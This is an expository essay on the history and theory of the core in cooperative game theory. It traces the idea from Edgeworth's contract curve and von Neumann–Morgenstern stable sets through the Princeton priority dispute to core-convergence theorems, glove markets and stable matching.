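Nakano (2026), in *Re-examining Edgeworth's "Field of Competition"*, objects more broadly to treating Edgeworth as a theorist of equilibrium. Nakano argues that Edgeworth saw competition as continual movement in a field, an idea he took from the physics of his time. On this reading, the contract curve is the boundary at which movement may stop, and extra competitors change which movements are possible.

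Some of the text supports this. Edgeworth derived the curve by asking which directions people would agree to move in, and he compared the field of competition to a field of force. He also thought that, when competition is imperfect, the result depends on where bargaining starts. With two pairs, traders starting near t = 0 may stop close to 0.414, while those starting near t = 1 may stop close to 0.586. Edgeworth compared this to the difference between a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until somebody buys, and an English one, in which it rises. The core includes both results but does not describe how people reach them.

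The definitions of settlement and final settlement concern only whether people can change a contract, not how they arrived at it. Edgeworth later wrote that "only the position of equilibrium is knowable", and he repeatedly denied that economists had a general theory of the path to it. Nakano's clearest example of endless movement comes from an 1897 paper in which two sellers with limited supplies keep undercutting each other and then raising their prices again. In *Mathematical Psychics*, by contrast, recontracting stops when one Y can no longer gain by leaving with both Xs.

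## How the core got its name, 1944 to 1959

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which founded cooperative game theory. They used undominated imputations in the book, but their solution was the stable set. A few years later a small group at Princeton University named these imputations the "core" and began to treat them as a solution too. Martin Shubik, a member of the group, noticed that Edgeworth had already had the idea.

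### Stable sets

The imputations in a stable set do not dominate one another, but together they dominate every imputation outside it. In the three-player majority game, where any two players can take the whole prize of 1, one stable set consists of (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). A move from one of these to another benefits only one player, who cannot force the change alone. Any other division gives at least two players less than ½, and those two can form a coalition and take ½ each.

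A coalition can block each of these three divisions. For example, player 3 can offer player 1 a share of 0.6 to abandon (½, ½, 0). But the resulting division, (0.6, 0, 0.4), is outside the set, and players 2 and 3 can replace it with (0, ½, ½), which is in the set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern thought of a stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society accepts. If some people depart from the standard, others can restore it.

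The same game has many other stable sets. In one, player 1 always gets 0.1 and the other two may divide the remaining 0.9 in any way, which resembles a convention that discriminates against player 1. There is a similar stable set for every fixed amount below ½ that player 1 could get. The theory gives no reason to expect one convention rather than another.

Shubik (1992), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that von Neumann thought it too early to look for solutions that select a single division. On a train from New York in 1952, Shubik suggested to him that Nash's theory of players who act separately might be useful in economics. Von Neumann replied that he did not particularly like it and that a cooperative theory made more social sense.

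### Why the undominated imputations were not enough

Von Neumann and Morgenstern began with constant-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other side's loss:

v(S) + v(N∖S) = v(N), for every coalition S other than N,

where N∖S is everyone outside S. Such a game is essential if v(N) is greater than the sum of what the players can get alone, so that there is something to gain by cooperating. The majority game is an example.

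No essential constant-sum game has a core. Suppose there were a core division. Player i would get at least v({i}), and the other players together would get at least v(N) − v({i}), which leaves player i with exactly v({i}). This holds for every player, so the shares would add up to the sum of what the players can get alone, which is less than v(N). But a core division must distribute all of v(N), so there cannot be one.

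Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended their theory to games that were not constant-sum by adding a fictitious player who loses whatever the real players gain. Their whole theory therefore rested on constant-sum games, and a solution that was empty in every essential constant-sum game must have looked unpromising.

In trade, by contrast, a coalition and the people it leaves out usually get less in total apart than together. The three towns save 100 together but only 80 if towns 1 and 2 leave town 3 out, and gaps like this make a core possible. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, associate all-or-nothing games like the majority game more with politics than with economics. They suggest that in economic life a new member usually adds something to what a coalition can earn.

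### The core inside every stable set

Every stable set contains the core. If a stable set left out a core division, some division in the set would have to dominate it, but nothing dominates a core division.

The core may not be stable, though. Towns 1 and 2 can block the division (65, 5, 30), since it gives them 70 together and they could save 80 on their own. But no core division dominates it, because the core never gives town 1 more than 60 or town 3 more than 20. Both would get less, so town 2 would have no partner for the change. Any stable set for the towns must therefore include some divisions that a coalition can block.

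Shapley and Shubik give a more extreme example, in which three players have 3 to divide and any pair could get 2. The core contains only (1, 1, 1), which does not dominate any division that gives two of the players at least 1 each, such as (0.4, 1.3, 1.3). A stable set must also include a curve of divisions through each of three regions, and Shapley and Shubik call these curves "more or less arbitrary". If each pair could get only 1, the game would be convex and the core would be the only stable set.

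Von Neumann and Morgenstern had no proof that every game has a stable set, and they wrote that the theory would need a fundamental change if some game had none. Shubik remembers Princeton's mathematicians thinking that if von Neumann conjectured that every game had a stable set, it probably did. The conjecture lasted more than twenty years. Lucas (1968), in *The Proof That a Game May Not Have a Solution*, gave a detailed proof that a ten-player game he had described the previous November has no stable set.

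Lucas's game has a core, but economists had already proved their main theorems about the core by 1964, before Lucas presented his game. Theorists therefore did not turn to the core because stable sets had failed. Some games also lack a core. *Games with No Solutions and Empty Cores* describes games with 14 or more players that have neither a stable set nor a core.

### Princeton in the early 1950s

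Shubik arrived at Princeton in the autumn of 1949 to study game theory and found little interest in it among the economists. Morgenstern's seminar had four students. The economist Jacob Viner liked to say that if game theory could not solve chess, it would be of little use for economic life, which is much more complicated. The mathematicians were far more welcoming. Shubik lived close to two of their graduate students, John Nash and Lloyd Shapley, and talked with them constantly.

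Shapley and another mathematics student, Donald Gillies, were trying to prove or disprove von Neumann's conjecture. They found some very strange stable sets, including one to which, Shubik says, you could append your signature. The core was useful in this work because every stable set must contain it, so a search for a stable set can start from the core. Gillies's 1953 doctoral thesis, *Some Theorems on N-Person Games*, studied the properties of stable sets, including their intersection, the set of divisions that belong to all of them.

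Shubik, who says he was the only one of them "meant to know some economics", remarked that Edgeworth's treatment of the contract curve already contained the undominated imputations and the device of adding identical traders. At first the group discussed Edgeworth in terms of stable sets. With two traders, the core is the only stable set, so this makes no difference. Shubik says the distinction between the core and stable sets became clear to them when they looked at two traders on each side.

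The market with Xs and Ys from the last section shows why. If utility is transferable, k Xs and m Ys can get a total of √(km). With two pairs, the core gives each X an amount t between 0.414 and 0.586 and each Y the rest of 1. But the divisions for all t from 0 to 1 form a stable set. Within this set, all the Xs prefer a higher t and all the Ys a lower one, and neither type can get anything without the other. In any division outside it, some X and some Y have less than 1 between them. They can leave together and split 1 as in one of the set's divisions.

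Suppose the traders start at t = 0.2 and one Y leaves with both Xs, as in Edgeworth's argument. The other Y can win back an X by offering more than the 0.28 each X now has. If everyone returns to the stable set on those terms, each Y gets less than 0.72, so the Y who left ends up with less than the original 0.8. A stable set can therefore describe Ys who choose not to leave because they foresee this loss. The core does not account for such restraint, and in this respect it is closer to Edgeworth's account of competition.

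### The dispute over priority

Several people have a claim to the core, partly because much of the early work circulated in notes, lectures and conversation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1952 | Shapley writes a note for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, on variants of the stable set |
| March 1953 | A conference on n-person games meets at Princeton, and Shapley contributes to its report |
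| 1953 | Gillies completes his thesis |
| Autumn 1953 | Shapley lectures at Princeton |
| March 1955 | Shapley writes a RAND paper on markets as cooperative games |
| 1959 | Gillies and Shubik publish articles in the same volume, *Contributions to the Theory of Games IV* |

Authors often cite Gillies's thesis and his 1959 article as the origin of the core. The American Economic Association's *Lloyd Shapley, Distinguished Fellow 2007* (2007) instead says that Shapley and Gillies usually share the credit. Zhao's *Three little-known and yet still significant contributions of Lloyd Shapley* (2018) argues that Shapley's 1955 paper, not Gillies's work, first defined the "core solution". These claims are easier to judge if we separate the origin of the word "core", the definition of the set, and the decision to treat the set as a solution.

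Aumann wrote in 1964 that Gillies and Shapley introduced the term "core" while studying stable sets. Shubik believed that Shapley chose it. Either account could be right, and Gillies and Shapley themselves may not have kept track of who chose the word.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the set repeatedly before it was called the core. In 1961, Aumann credited Gillies with the first explicit definition. Blume, in *A short and nice survey of Loyd Shapley contributions*, finds the modern core in both Gillies's thesis and Shapley's 1952 note, *Notes on the N-Person Game, III*. RAND's summary of the note mentions a concept called "G-stability" and several new definitions of "solution" based on it, but doesn't mention the core by name.

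If Gillies's subject was the intersection of the stable sets, it was not quite the same as the core. *A Counterexample in Game Theory* (Lucas, 1967) describes a five-player game with only one stable set, which is strictly larger than the core. The intersection is therefore that one set, and it contains divisions that a coalition can block. Lucas's game disproved two conjectures that Shapley had stated in the March 1953 conference report, so Shapley was probably already asking how the core and stable sets were related some months before his lectures.

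Accounts disagree most about who made the core a solution in its own right. In 1964 Aumann credited Shapley's lectures of autumn 1953. Shubik had also thought the suggestion was Shapley's, until Shapley told him it came out of their conversations about Edgeworth. Shubik dated their understanding of the core as a separate solution only to "sometime between 1952 and 1959".

All of this testimony is imperfect. Aumann wrote much closer to the events than Shubik did, but he came to Princeton after many of the early group had left. Shubik was there, but he wrote his first draft from memory some forty years later. He then checked it against his diaries and with Shapley. Shapley's remark carries some weight because he was giving away credit that Shubik had been ready to give him.

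These accounts can all be roughly true. Shubik's remark about Edgeworth may have prompted the idea, which Shapley then developed and taught. In that case, 1955 is too late a date for the idea, though it might be right for the first full written definition of the core as a solution. Even that is uncertain, because Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing "Edgeworth Market Games"*, reports that Shubik's 1982 book traced Shapley's introduction of the core to the conference report of March 1953, a duplicated typescript that few people outside the group would have seen. Gillies still has a claim to an early definition, but the case that he was the one who proposed the core as a solution is weak.

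### "Edgeworth Market Games"

Shubik wrote most of his paper on Edgeworth in 1955 and 1956, during a year at a research centre in California. In the paper, which appeared in 1959, he told economists that a concept from game theory was already present in a classic of economics. He explained that if a division is in the core, there is "no motivation for any group to recontract".

Shubik knew that utility is not transferable in Edgeworth's market, but he assumed it was transferable because this made the mathematics much easier. Under that assumption, he proved that the core shrinks towards the competitive outcome as the number of traders of each type grows. Many economists in the 1950s thought the assumption made cooperative game theory almost useless. They objected that it required a magic "utility pill", worth the same to everybody, that players could pass around. Debreu and Scarf in 1963,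 and Aumann in 1964, did without the assumption.

The paper also considers markets where only one side grows. For one class of games, Shubik showed that as more customers face a single monopolist, the core approaches an outcome in which the monopolist takes all the gains from trade. For example, if a homeowner would accept 150,000 dollars and a single buyer would pay up to 200,000, any price between these amounts is in the core. If a second buyer would also pay up to 200,000, the price must be 200,000, because at any lower price the owner and the buyer left out could make a deal that is better for both.

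This does not happen in every market. Suppose one X and any k Ys can together get √k, so that X and 100 Ys can get 10. Giving each Y 0.05 and X the other 5 is in the core, because X and any k of the Ys already receive 5 + 0.05k, which is never less than √k. With each Y's share adjusted for their number, the Ys can keep half the total however many there are, because each new Y brings goods that X can use. A second buyer, by contrast, adds nothing to the total gain from selling one house.

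Shubik found that with two monopolists instead of one, the core contains a range of possible divisions between them. He also connected the core with returns to scale. If people produce less per head in larger groups, some smaller group can do better on its own however the total is divided, so the core is empty.

In an autobiographical draft from about 1993, which Gordon quotes, Shubik says that he had only some help from the game theorist Howard Raiffa in checking his mathematics, and that the paper "appeared with several false theorems". The paper was influential mainly because of the connection it made. In the same draft, Shubik described Edgeworth's work as a precursor of the cooperative approach to markets, a more modest claim than that Edgeworth invented the core of a general game.

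### Did game theorists call it the contract curve?

Economists often write as if "core" were simply a new name for the contract curve. The History of Economic Thought Website's *Edgeworth's Conjecture*, for example, says that we now call the contract curve the core, "after Shubik". A reader could easily infer that early cooperative game theorists themselves called the core the "contract curve".

J. P. Mayberry, Nash and Shubik used the phrase "contract curve" in 1953, when they compared six solutions to a market with two firms. Edgeworth's contract curve was one of the six, and they called it a solution "only in the sense that it restricts the possibilities". But with only two firms, the part of the curve that both would accept is the core, so this isn't evidence that they used the phrase for games in general. If Aumann's account is right, the Princeton group was already using "core" for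 general games by then.

In 1963, Shapley and Shubik used "contract curve" for the trades between two people that neither could improve on by refusing to trade, and "core" for games with any number of players. In 1964, Aumann called the core a generalization of the contract curve, but later in the same paper he wrote that Edgeworth had studied the core under the name "contract curve."

"Generalization" is the better description because, with more than two traders, the core corresponds to Edgeworth's final settlements and is usually only part of the curve. In the theory of larger markets, the counterpart of the full curve is a stable set. Shapley and Shubik wrote in 1967, in a passage Gordon quotes, that the "whole contract curve will remain as a cooperative solution" however many traders there are.

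## Why the core shrinks to competitive outcomes in large markets

Edgeworth's X and Y could settle anywhere from t = 0 to t = 1, but two such pairs could settle only between 0.414 and 0.586. As more pairs join, the range narrows toward t = ½, the competitive equilibrium. Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that the core also shrinks to the competitive equilibria in a much wider class of markets. A year later, Aumann described a market in which the core and the competitive equilibria are exactly the same.

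### Competitive outcomes are always stable

One half of the result, that every competitive equilibrium is in the core, holds in markets of any size. Suppose a coalition S could upset a competitive equilibrium by redistributing its members' endowments so that all of them were better off. Each member's new bundle must cost more than their endowment at the equilibrium prices, since otherwise they would have bought it. Together, then, the new bundles cost more than the endowments. But they contain the same goods, so they must cost the same, and no such coalition can exist.

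Suppose Ann has 10 loaves, and Ben and Bea have 10 cheeses each. In equilibrium, a loaf costs as much as two cheeses. Ann ends up with 5 loaves and 10 cheeses, and Ben and Bea each end up with 2½ loaves and 5 cheeses. If a cheese costs 1, Ann and Ben started with goods worth 30 in total. For both to do better without Bea, Ann would need a bundle worth more than 20 and Ben one worth more than 10, but together these would be worth more than the goods they started with.

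A list of competitive prices is therefore a short proof that an outcome is stable against all 2^n − 1 coalitions. In a small market, though, many non-competitive outcomes are stable too.

### Adding more pairs

At the point t in Edgeworth's market, each X has utility t and each Y has 1 − t. A coalition of k Xs and m Ys can divide a total of √(km) in any way, so it can block when

√(km) > kt + m(1 − t).

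If the coalition has more Xs than Ys, this simplifies to t < 1/(1 + √(k/m)). The closer k/m is to 1, the more values of t the coalition can block. With r pairs, the closest ratio above 1 comes from all r Xs and r − 1 Ys. The lowest t in the core is therefore

√(r−1) / (√(r−1) + √r),

and the highest is 1 minus this number. The width of the range is (√r − √(r−1))², or about 1/(4r).

| Pairs | Lowest t | Highest t | Width |
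|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 0.586 | 0.172 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.551 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.513 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.4987 | 0.5013 | 0.0025 |

The same limits follow from what one trader adds to the market. All r pairs reach a total of r, and without one Y they would reach √(r(r−1)). If that Y gets more than the difference, the others do better by leaving it out. That limit, which also applies to each X, is 0.586 with two pairs and falls towards ½ as the market grows. An X and a Y have 1 to share, so in a very large market neither can get much more or less than ½.

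### The Debreu–Scarf theorem

Debreu and Scarf allowed any number of goods and any finite number of types of trader. In the r-fold replica of an economy there are r copies of each type, with the same endowment and the same preferences. Their theorem assumes that:

- everyone always wants more of every good;
- preferences are continuous;
- preferences are strictly convex, so that a mixture of two different bundles is always better than the worse of them;
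- everyone starts with some of every good.

Under these conditions, if an allocation stays in the core however many times the economy is replicated, it is a competitive equilibrium. Edgeworth's market narrowly fails the theorem's assumptions because the Xs start with none of good b, but the calculation above shows that its core still converges.

The proof here follows Border and Starr (2010), in *Lecture Notes for February 22*. It begins by showing that identical traders get identical bundles in a core allocation. If they did not, the worst-treated trader of each type could form a group and give each member the average bundle of that member's type. The group has enough goods to do this, because these averages add up to one endowment of each type. Nobody in the group loses, and anyone whose type got unequal bundles gains, since the average is better than the worst. The group can spread that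 gain among its members, so it can block the allocation. One bundle for each type is therefore enough to describe a core allocation, however many traders of each type there are.

Now consider net trades, meaning the changes that take a trader from their endowment to some other bundle. For each type, collect every net trade that its members would prefer to the proposed allocation. Let P be the set of all weighted averages of these trades, across all the types. If P contained zero, there would be preferred trades zᵢ and weights αᵢ, adding up to 1, for which

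Σ αᵢ zᵢ = 0.

If the weights are 4/7 and 3/7, for example, four traders of one type and three of another can carry out these trades among themselves, and all seven gain. If the weights are not exact fractions, the coalition can use fractions close to them and adjust the trades slightly. With enough copies of each type, the adjustments are too small to cancel anyone's gain. So if P contains zero, some coalition can block the allocation in a large enough replica. If an allocation remains unblocked in every replica, its P therefore cannot contain zero.

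At t = 0.45, for example, each X could give up 0.478 of a for 0.391 of b, and each Y could give up 0.522 of b for 0.637 of a. All of them would gain slightly. The trades balance when there are four Xs for every three Ys, so a coalition making these trades can form only in a market with at least four pairs.

Because P is convex and does not contain zero, there is a flat boundary through zero with all of P on one side. The direction of that boundary gives prices at which every trade in P costs zero or more, so any bundle a trader prefers to the proposed one costs at least as much as the trader's endowment. Some preferred bundles are arbitrarily close to the proposed one, so the proposed bundle must cost at least that much too. But the proposed bundles together contain the same goods as the endowments, so their total costs are equal, and each trader's bundle must cost exactly as much as the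 trader's endowment.

In an equilibrium, any bundle a person prefers to the one they receive must cost strictly more than their endowment. Suppose a preferred bundle cost exactly the same as the endowment. Because preferences are continuous, a slightly smaller bundle would still be preferred, and it would cost less than the endowment, which the previous step rules out. This argument fails for someone whose endowment is worth nothing, so Debreu and Scarf assumed that everyone owns some of every good.

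Prices also explain why t = 0.45 drops out of the core in a large market. Everyone at that allocation values the two goods one for one, so only equal prices match their valuations. At those prices, each X started with goods worth 1 and ended with goods worth 0.9, in effect paying a subsidy of 0.1 to a Y. If the Xs leave with slightly fewer Ys, they pay fewer subsidies, and in a large market their mix of goods is almost as good as before.

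### A continuum of traders

Aumann thought replicas were a poor description of real markets. The theorem needs many more traders of each type than there are types, whereas real people differ in what they own and want. He also argued that perfect competition requires each trader's influence to be exactly zero, which is impossible with a finite number of traders. His own model has a trader for every point on the line from 0 to 1. He compared this to fluid mechanics, where physicists treat a liquid as continuous although it consists of molecules.

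The size of a coalition is the share of the line it covers. For example, the traders between 0.2 and 0.5 make up 30% of the market. A coalition's total endowment is the integral of its members' endowments rather than their sum. A single trader or any finite group has size zero and does not affect any integral. Aumann called groups of size zero null and did not let them block.

He excluded null groups because they have no influence on the market, but counting them would also make the definition of blocking useless. A coalition can give its members any bundles whose integral equals the integral of their endowments. For a null group both integrals are zero whatever the bundles are, so it could promise its members anything and would block every allocation.

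If null groups are ignored, the core is the set of competitive allocations. The proof resembles Debreu and Scarf's but needs much weaker assumptions. Coalitions can contain traders in any proportions, so no rounding is necessary. Nobody needs to own some of every good. Preferences need not be convex, because a group of similar traders can split between two bundles and so reach an average that none of them would want individually. Aumann still assumed that people always want more and that their preferences are continuous.

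By the theorem, the two sets are equal, but both could be empty. Aumann reported that an equilibrium exists if each trader's preferences form a consistent ranking of all bundles.

### Finite markets and the speed of convergence

Robert Anderson showed in 1978 how close the core of a finite market must be to equilibrium, without replicas and without convex preferences. Starr (2010), in *Lecture Notes for February 24, Supplement*, gives a version for N goods. Let M be the largest amount of any one good that any N people own between them. For every core allocation there are prices, adding up to 1, such that

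Σ |p·(xᵢ − ωᵢ)| ≤ 2M,

where xᵢ is person i's bundle and ωᵢ is their endowment. The left side adds up how far everyone is from balancing their budget. A similar inequality, also with 2M on the right, limits how much cheaper than their endowments the bundles people would prefer can be.

The bound does not grow with the number of people, so the average error approaches zero as long as no individual's endowment becomes huge. In Edgeworth's market M is 2, because two Xs own two units of a. The total error is therefore at most 4, or 0.02 per trader with 100 pairs. The actual error is much smaller, since even at the ends of the core each trader is only about 0.0013 away from a balanced budget.

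The proof relies on the Shapley–Folkman theorem. Without replicas, the ideal blocking coalition might include a fractional number of traders of some kind, such as 37.4. The theorem implies that, with N goods, at most N people need to join fractionally, however large the market is. Leaving them out creates an error of limited size, which is tiny per person in a large market.

Even when the average error is small, a few people may trade on very different terms, and theorems that limit every individual's error usually need stronger assumptions. The range in Edgeworth's market roughly halves whenever the number of pairs doubles. Cheng (1981), in *What is the Normal Rate of Convergence of the Core?*, found that this rate is typical. With smooth preferences, and under some technical conditions, the gap between core and competitive allocations is inversely proportional to the number of traders.

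### How large must the coalitions be?

The limits for 100 pairs come from a coalition of 199 people, and it is hard to picture 199 people organising in order to exclude one. Barman and Echenique (2019), in *The Edgeworth Conjecture with Small Coalitions and Approximate Equilibria in Large Economies*, doubt that very large coalitions could even agree on what they wanted. They therefore let only coalitions up to a fixed size block. For replica economies with h types, ℓ goods and sufficiently curved utility functions, they prove that a size proportional to

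h²ℓ/ε²

is enough to bring every remaining allocation within ε of a competitive equilibrium. This size does not depend on the number of traders. In Edgeworth's market, groups of nine or fewer narrow the range to between 0.472 and 0.528. Adding more pairs does not narrow it further unless larger groups can form.

Schmeidler (1972), in *A Remark on the Core of an Atomless Economy*, proved a similar result for a continuum of traders. He showed that if no small coalition can block an allocation, no coalition can. A small coalition here means a small share of the market, which still contains infinitely many traders.

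Blocking coalitions are also very common in large markets. *On Blocking Coalitions* shows that about half of all coalitions of any given relative size can block a Pareto efficient allocation that is not close to competitive. Edgeworth's market shows why. At t = 0.45, a coalition can block if it has more Xs than Ys, but less than 49% more. With thousands of pairs, a coalition chosen at random almost always has similar numbers of each, and more Xs about half the time.

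In the secret majority, by contrast, only one coalition in a vast number could block. If half of all coalitions can block, twenty random checks have only about a one-in-a-million chance of missing them all. A tester may not need to check coalitions at all. Barman and Echenique give an efficient method for deciding whether any prices make a given allocation approximately competitive. The allocation is in the core if exact prices exist, and a coalition of moderate size can block it if not even approximate prices exist. Testing an equilibrium can be much easier than finding one.

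Traders also have to know one another to form a coalition. Kirman, Oddou and Weber (1986), in *Stochastic Communication and Coalition Formation*, link traders at random and allow coalitions only among those who are connected directly or indirectly. In large markets, coalitions can still block non-competitive outcomes if the chance of a link does not fall too quickly as the number of traders grows.

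### Large traders

Adding small traders does not guarantee competition if one trader remains large. Suppose all the Xs in a continuum version of Edgeworth's market form a cartel that acts as one trader. As with Edgeworth's union of two Ys, the other side can no longer form a coalition with only some of the members, so the core includes every t from ½ to 1. The cartel can also give different Ys different terms, as long as none gets more than ½.

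Clark (2021), in *Core equivalence with large agents*, studies a class of markets with two types of trader, where each type always values the goods at the same fixed rates. Clark proves that if one type consists of a single large trader and there is something to gain from trade, the core always contains an allocation that no prices could produce. In that allocation, the large trader takes the whole gain.

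Two large traders can be enough to restore competition. Clark cites Benyamin Shitovitz's 1973 theorem that the core is competitive if there are at least two large traders and they all have the same endowment and the same convex preferences. Suppose the Xs form two equal cartels and t = 0.6, so each Y gets 0.4. One cartel could leave with 78% of the Ys, pay each of them slightly more than 0.4 and still gain. This incentive disappears only at t = ½. Jean Gabszewicz and Jean-François Mertens had found in 1971 that small traders can also restore competition if enough of them have the same endowment and preferences as the large one.

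These theorems assume that the two cartels do not merge or collude. Both cartels would gain by doing so, since together they could again hold out for any t up to 1.

### People who have enough

Debreu, Scarf and Aumann all assumed that people always want more. *Stronger core results with multidimensional prices* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies markets where that is false because each person can use only one item. It discusses an example by Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in which three people must each get one ticket from a stock of one A ticket and two B tickets. The three trade probabilities of getting each type of ticket, and each starts with a ⅓ chance of A and a ⅔ chance of B. Persons 1 and 2 value A at 2 and B at 1. Person 3 values B at 1 and has no use for A.

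No prices balance supply and demand here. If A costs no more than B, persons 1 and 2 both want A for certain. If A costs more, they can't afford more than the ⅓ chance of it they already have, so nobody buys person 3's share. Person 3 gets B for certain and has nothing to spend the leftover money on.

The core does not shrink either. Once person 3 is sure of B, no coalition can offer person 3 anything better, so neither person 3 nor any copy joins a blocking coalition. Persons 1 and 2 and their copies each own only a ⅓ chance of A, so they can't block a division that gives each of them at least that much. The core therefore allows person 1 any chance of A from ⅓ to ⅔, whatever the size of the market.

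Braverman and colleagues make blocking easier. They let members of a coalition contribute what the proposal gives them, instead of their endowments, and require only that those members end up no worse off. As the market grows, the allocations that pass this stricter test converge to a modified competitive equilibrium, in which other people receive the money that satisfied people leave unspent. The modified equilibrium does not determine how persons 1 and 2 should share that money.

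In an economy with production, the core also depends on what each coalition could make by itself. Lopes and Turchick (2026), in *Core equivalence in coalition production economies*, allow a group to produce more than its members could separately, as when eleven footballers play in specialised positions that would make no sense for two. They prove that the core still converges to the competitive equilibria under decreasing returns to scale, and they point out that a well-known 1974 proof by Volker Böhm relied on an unstated assumption of constant returns. Their definition of equilibrium already includes coalitional stability, because the profit shares must be in the core of a game, meaning that no group could improve on them by setting up its own firm at the going prices.

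Private information can also prevent convergence, as *On the Failure of Core Convergence in Economies with Asymmetric Information* reports.

### A thousand left shoes

Suppose 1,000 people each own a left shoe and 1,001 people each own a right shoe. A pair is worth 10 dollars and a single shoe is worth nothing. Together, the owners can make 1,000 pairs, worth 10,000 dollars. They could make just as many without any one of the right-shoe owners, so every right-shoe owner gets nothing in a core division. The left-shoe owners share the 10,000 dollars, and each gets 10.

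With one fewer right shoe, there would be equal numbers of left and right shoes, and the core would include every division in which owners get p for each left shoe and 10 − p for each right shoe, for any p from 0 to 10. With two fewer, the right-shoe owners would get everything. Critics find it absurd that one shoe in two thousand makes so much difference.

Competitive prices behave the same way. At any positive price for right shoes, 1,001 people want to sell one and there are only 1,000 left shoes to match, so the price must fall to zero. Apartsin and Holzman (2003), in *The core and the bargaining set in glove-market games*, prove that the core and the competitive outcomes coincide in markets of this kind whenever each trader owns one unit of one good. With equal numbers of left and right shoes, both include the whole range of prices, however large the market. The core converges to the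 set of competitive equilibria, which need not be a single point.

This reply shows that the core is no worse than the theory of competitive prices, but one could reasonably conclude that both are too sensitive to the small surplus of right shoes. Suppose the left-shoe owners get 5 dollars each and the right-shoe owners share the other 5,000, which is about 4.995 each. Coalitions can block this division, but none can gain more than about a quarter of a cent per member, so an organising cost slightly above that would make it stable. The exact core contains only the extreme division, while an approximate core could include almost any division.

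Markets that match people in pairs show the same sensitivity. Ashlagi, Kanoria and Leshno (2017) study such markets when everyone has different, randomly chosen preferences, and find that even the slightest imbalance between the two sides leaves essentially one stable matching. People on the scarcer side get one of their top choices, while those on the other side do little better than with a random partner.

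Michael Maschler raised a different objection, using a market with only five traders. Two of them own two left shoes each, and three own one right shoe each. With four left shoes and three right ones, the core again gives the left-shoe owners nothing and each right-shoe owner 10. But if either left-shoe owner withdrew, the others could make two pairs instead of three. As Apartsin and Holzman put it, there are too many left shoes but not too many people who own them. The bargaining set, which lets players answer objections, includes divisions that give each left-shoe owner up to 15. Maschler thought this more sensible, and for such a small market he seems right.

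### Does the theorem justify price-taking?

Barman and Echenique describe the convergence of the core as economists' basic justification for assuming that people take prices as given. The convergence helps with the gap Serrano identified, which is that nobody in the model sets the prices. The core is defined without prices, but in a large market the stable allocations are the ones that prices would produce. Serrano notes that several other solution concepts also lead to competitive outcomes in large economies, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of the core.

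However, an outcome can be competitive even when individuals have good reason to try to change the prices. The core outcome in Maschler's market is exactly competitive, but a left-shoe owner who threw one shoe away would leave three left shoes and three right ones. That owner could then get as much as 10 dollars instead of nothing, and so should not take prices as given. For this reason, Koutsougeras and Ziros argue in *Decentralization of the Core Through Nash Equilibrium* that the convergence theorems need a companion result. They show that in large finite economies, core allocations are also approximately Nash equilibria, so individuals gain little or nothing by trying to manipulate the prices.

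Groups could still manipulate prices. The 1,001 right-shoe owners could pay two members of the group to throw their shoes away. The remaining 999 right shoes would then be worth 10 dollars each, or 9,990 dollars to share among all 1,001 people. In the theory, people can easily organise to break an agreement but cannot organise to hold out for a better one. Edgeworth thought real unions and cartels did hold out in this way. Aumann also said that his model does not apply where some traders are individually important, and mentioned General Motors as an example.

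Organising is also never free. In a passage that HET Website's *The Continuum Economy* quotes, the economist Tjalling Koopmans wrote in 1974 of "the various barriers on coalition formation existing in society". Even low barriers can matter a great deal. In Edgeworth's market, the most that a coalition of any size can gain at t is

½(√(1 + (1 − 2t)²) − 1)

per member. This is about (1 − 2t)²/4, so halving the distance from t = ½ cuts the possible gain to a quarter. Near the competitive outcome, there is very little to gain by leaving.

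Suppose that each person who leaves loses 0.005 in utility, which is 1% of the average utility of ½. No coalition can then profitably block any t between 0.429 and 0.571, however many traders there are. That range is almost as wide as the one for two pairs who lose nothing by recontracting.

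## Matching, auctions and shared costs

When people are choosing partners, two of them are enough to upset an arrangement, whereas upsetting a nearly competitive price in a large market may take a coalition of hundreds. In *College Admissions and the Stability of Marriage*, Gale and Shapley (1962, reprinted 2013) imagined a community in which each man ranks the women and each woman ranks the men. They called a set of marriages unstable if a man and a woman who are not married to each other would both prefer each other to their current partners. If people can stay single, the marriages are also unstable when anyone would rather be single than stay with their partner.

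If a set of marriages passes this test for couples and individuals, no larger coalition can block it either. If a coalition S could block the marriages, its members could pair off among themselves, or stay single, in a way that made all of them better off. Any member who would be single could block alone by leaving their present partner. Any member who would have a new partner could block with that partner, who also belongs to S and also gains, so the two could leave without the rest of S.

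The core therefore consists of exactly the stable sets of marriages. With n men and n women, testing whether a set of marriages is stable requires checking n² couples and 2n individuals. For 50 men and 50 women, that is 2,600 checks, instead of one for each of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible coalitions.

Gale and Shapley also proved that stable marriages always exist, by giving a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman provisionally keeps her best proposal and rejects the rest. The rejected men propose to their next choices, and each woman again keeps her best offer, even if she has to drop a man she was keeping. This continues until nobody has a new proposal to make. If a man would prefer another woman to his wife, he must have proposed to her earlier, and she must have rejected him for somebody she liked better. She only ever replaces a man with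 one she prefers, so she likes her husband better than the man she rejected and will not leave with him.

A market can have several stable outcomes. In one of Gale and Shapley's examples, with three men and three women, one stable outcome gives every man his first choice and every woman her last. The reverse is also stable, and so is an outcome in which everybody gets their second choice. When the men propose, every man does at least as well as in any other stable outcome.

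The existence result depends on the matching being two-sided. Suppose four students must share two rooms. The first student likes the second best, the second likes the third best, and the third likes the first best. All three like the fourth least. Whoever rooms with the fourth student is the first choice of one of the other two, and both would rather room together, so the core is empty, as in the three-player majority game.

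### Hospitals and new doctors

Roth (1991), in *A Natural Experiment in the Organization of Entry Level Labor Markets*, reports that checking pairs is still enough when hospitals hire several doctors each, if each doctor takes one job and a hospital's ranking of a doctor does not depend on which others it hires. The result concerns the strict core, where a coalition can block an outcome if at least one member gains and none loses. This condition matters because a hospital that replaces one doctor usually wants to keep the others, who gain nothing from the change.

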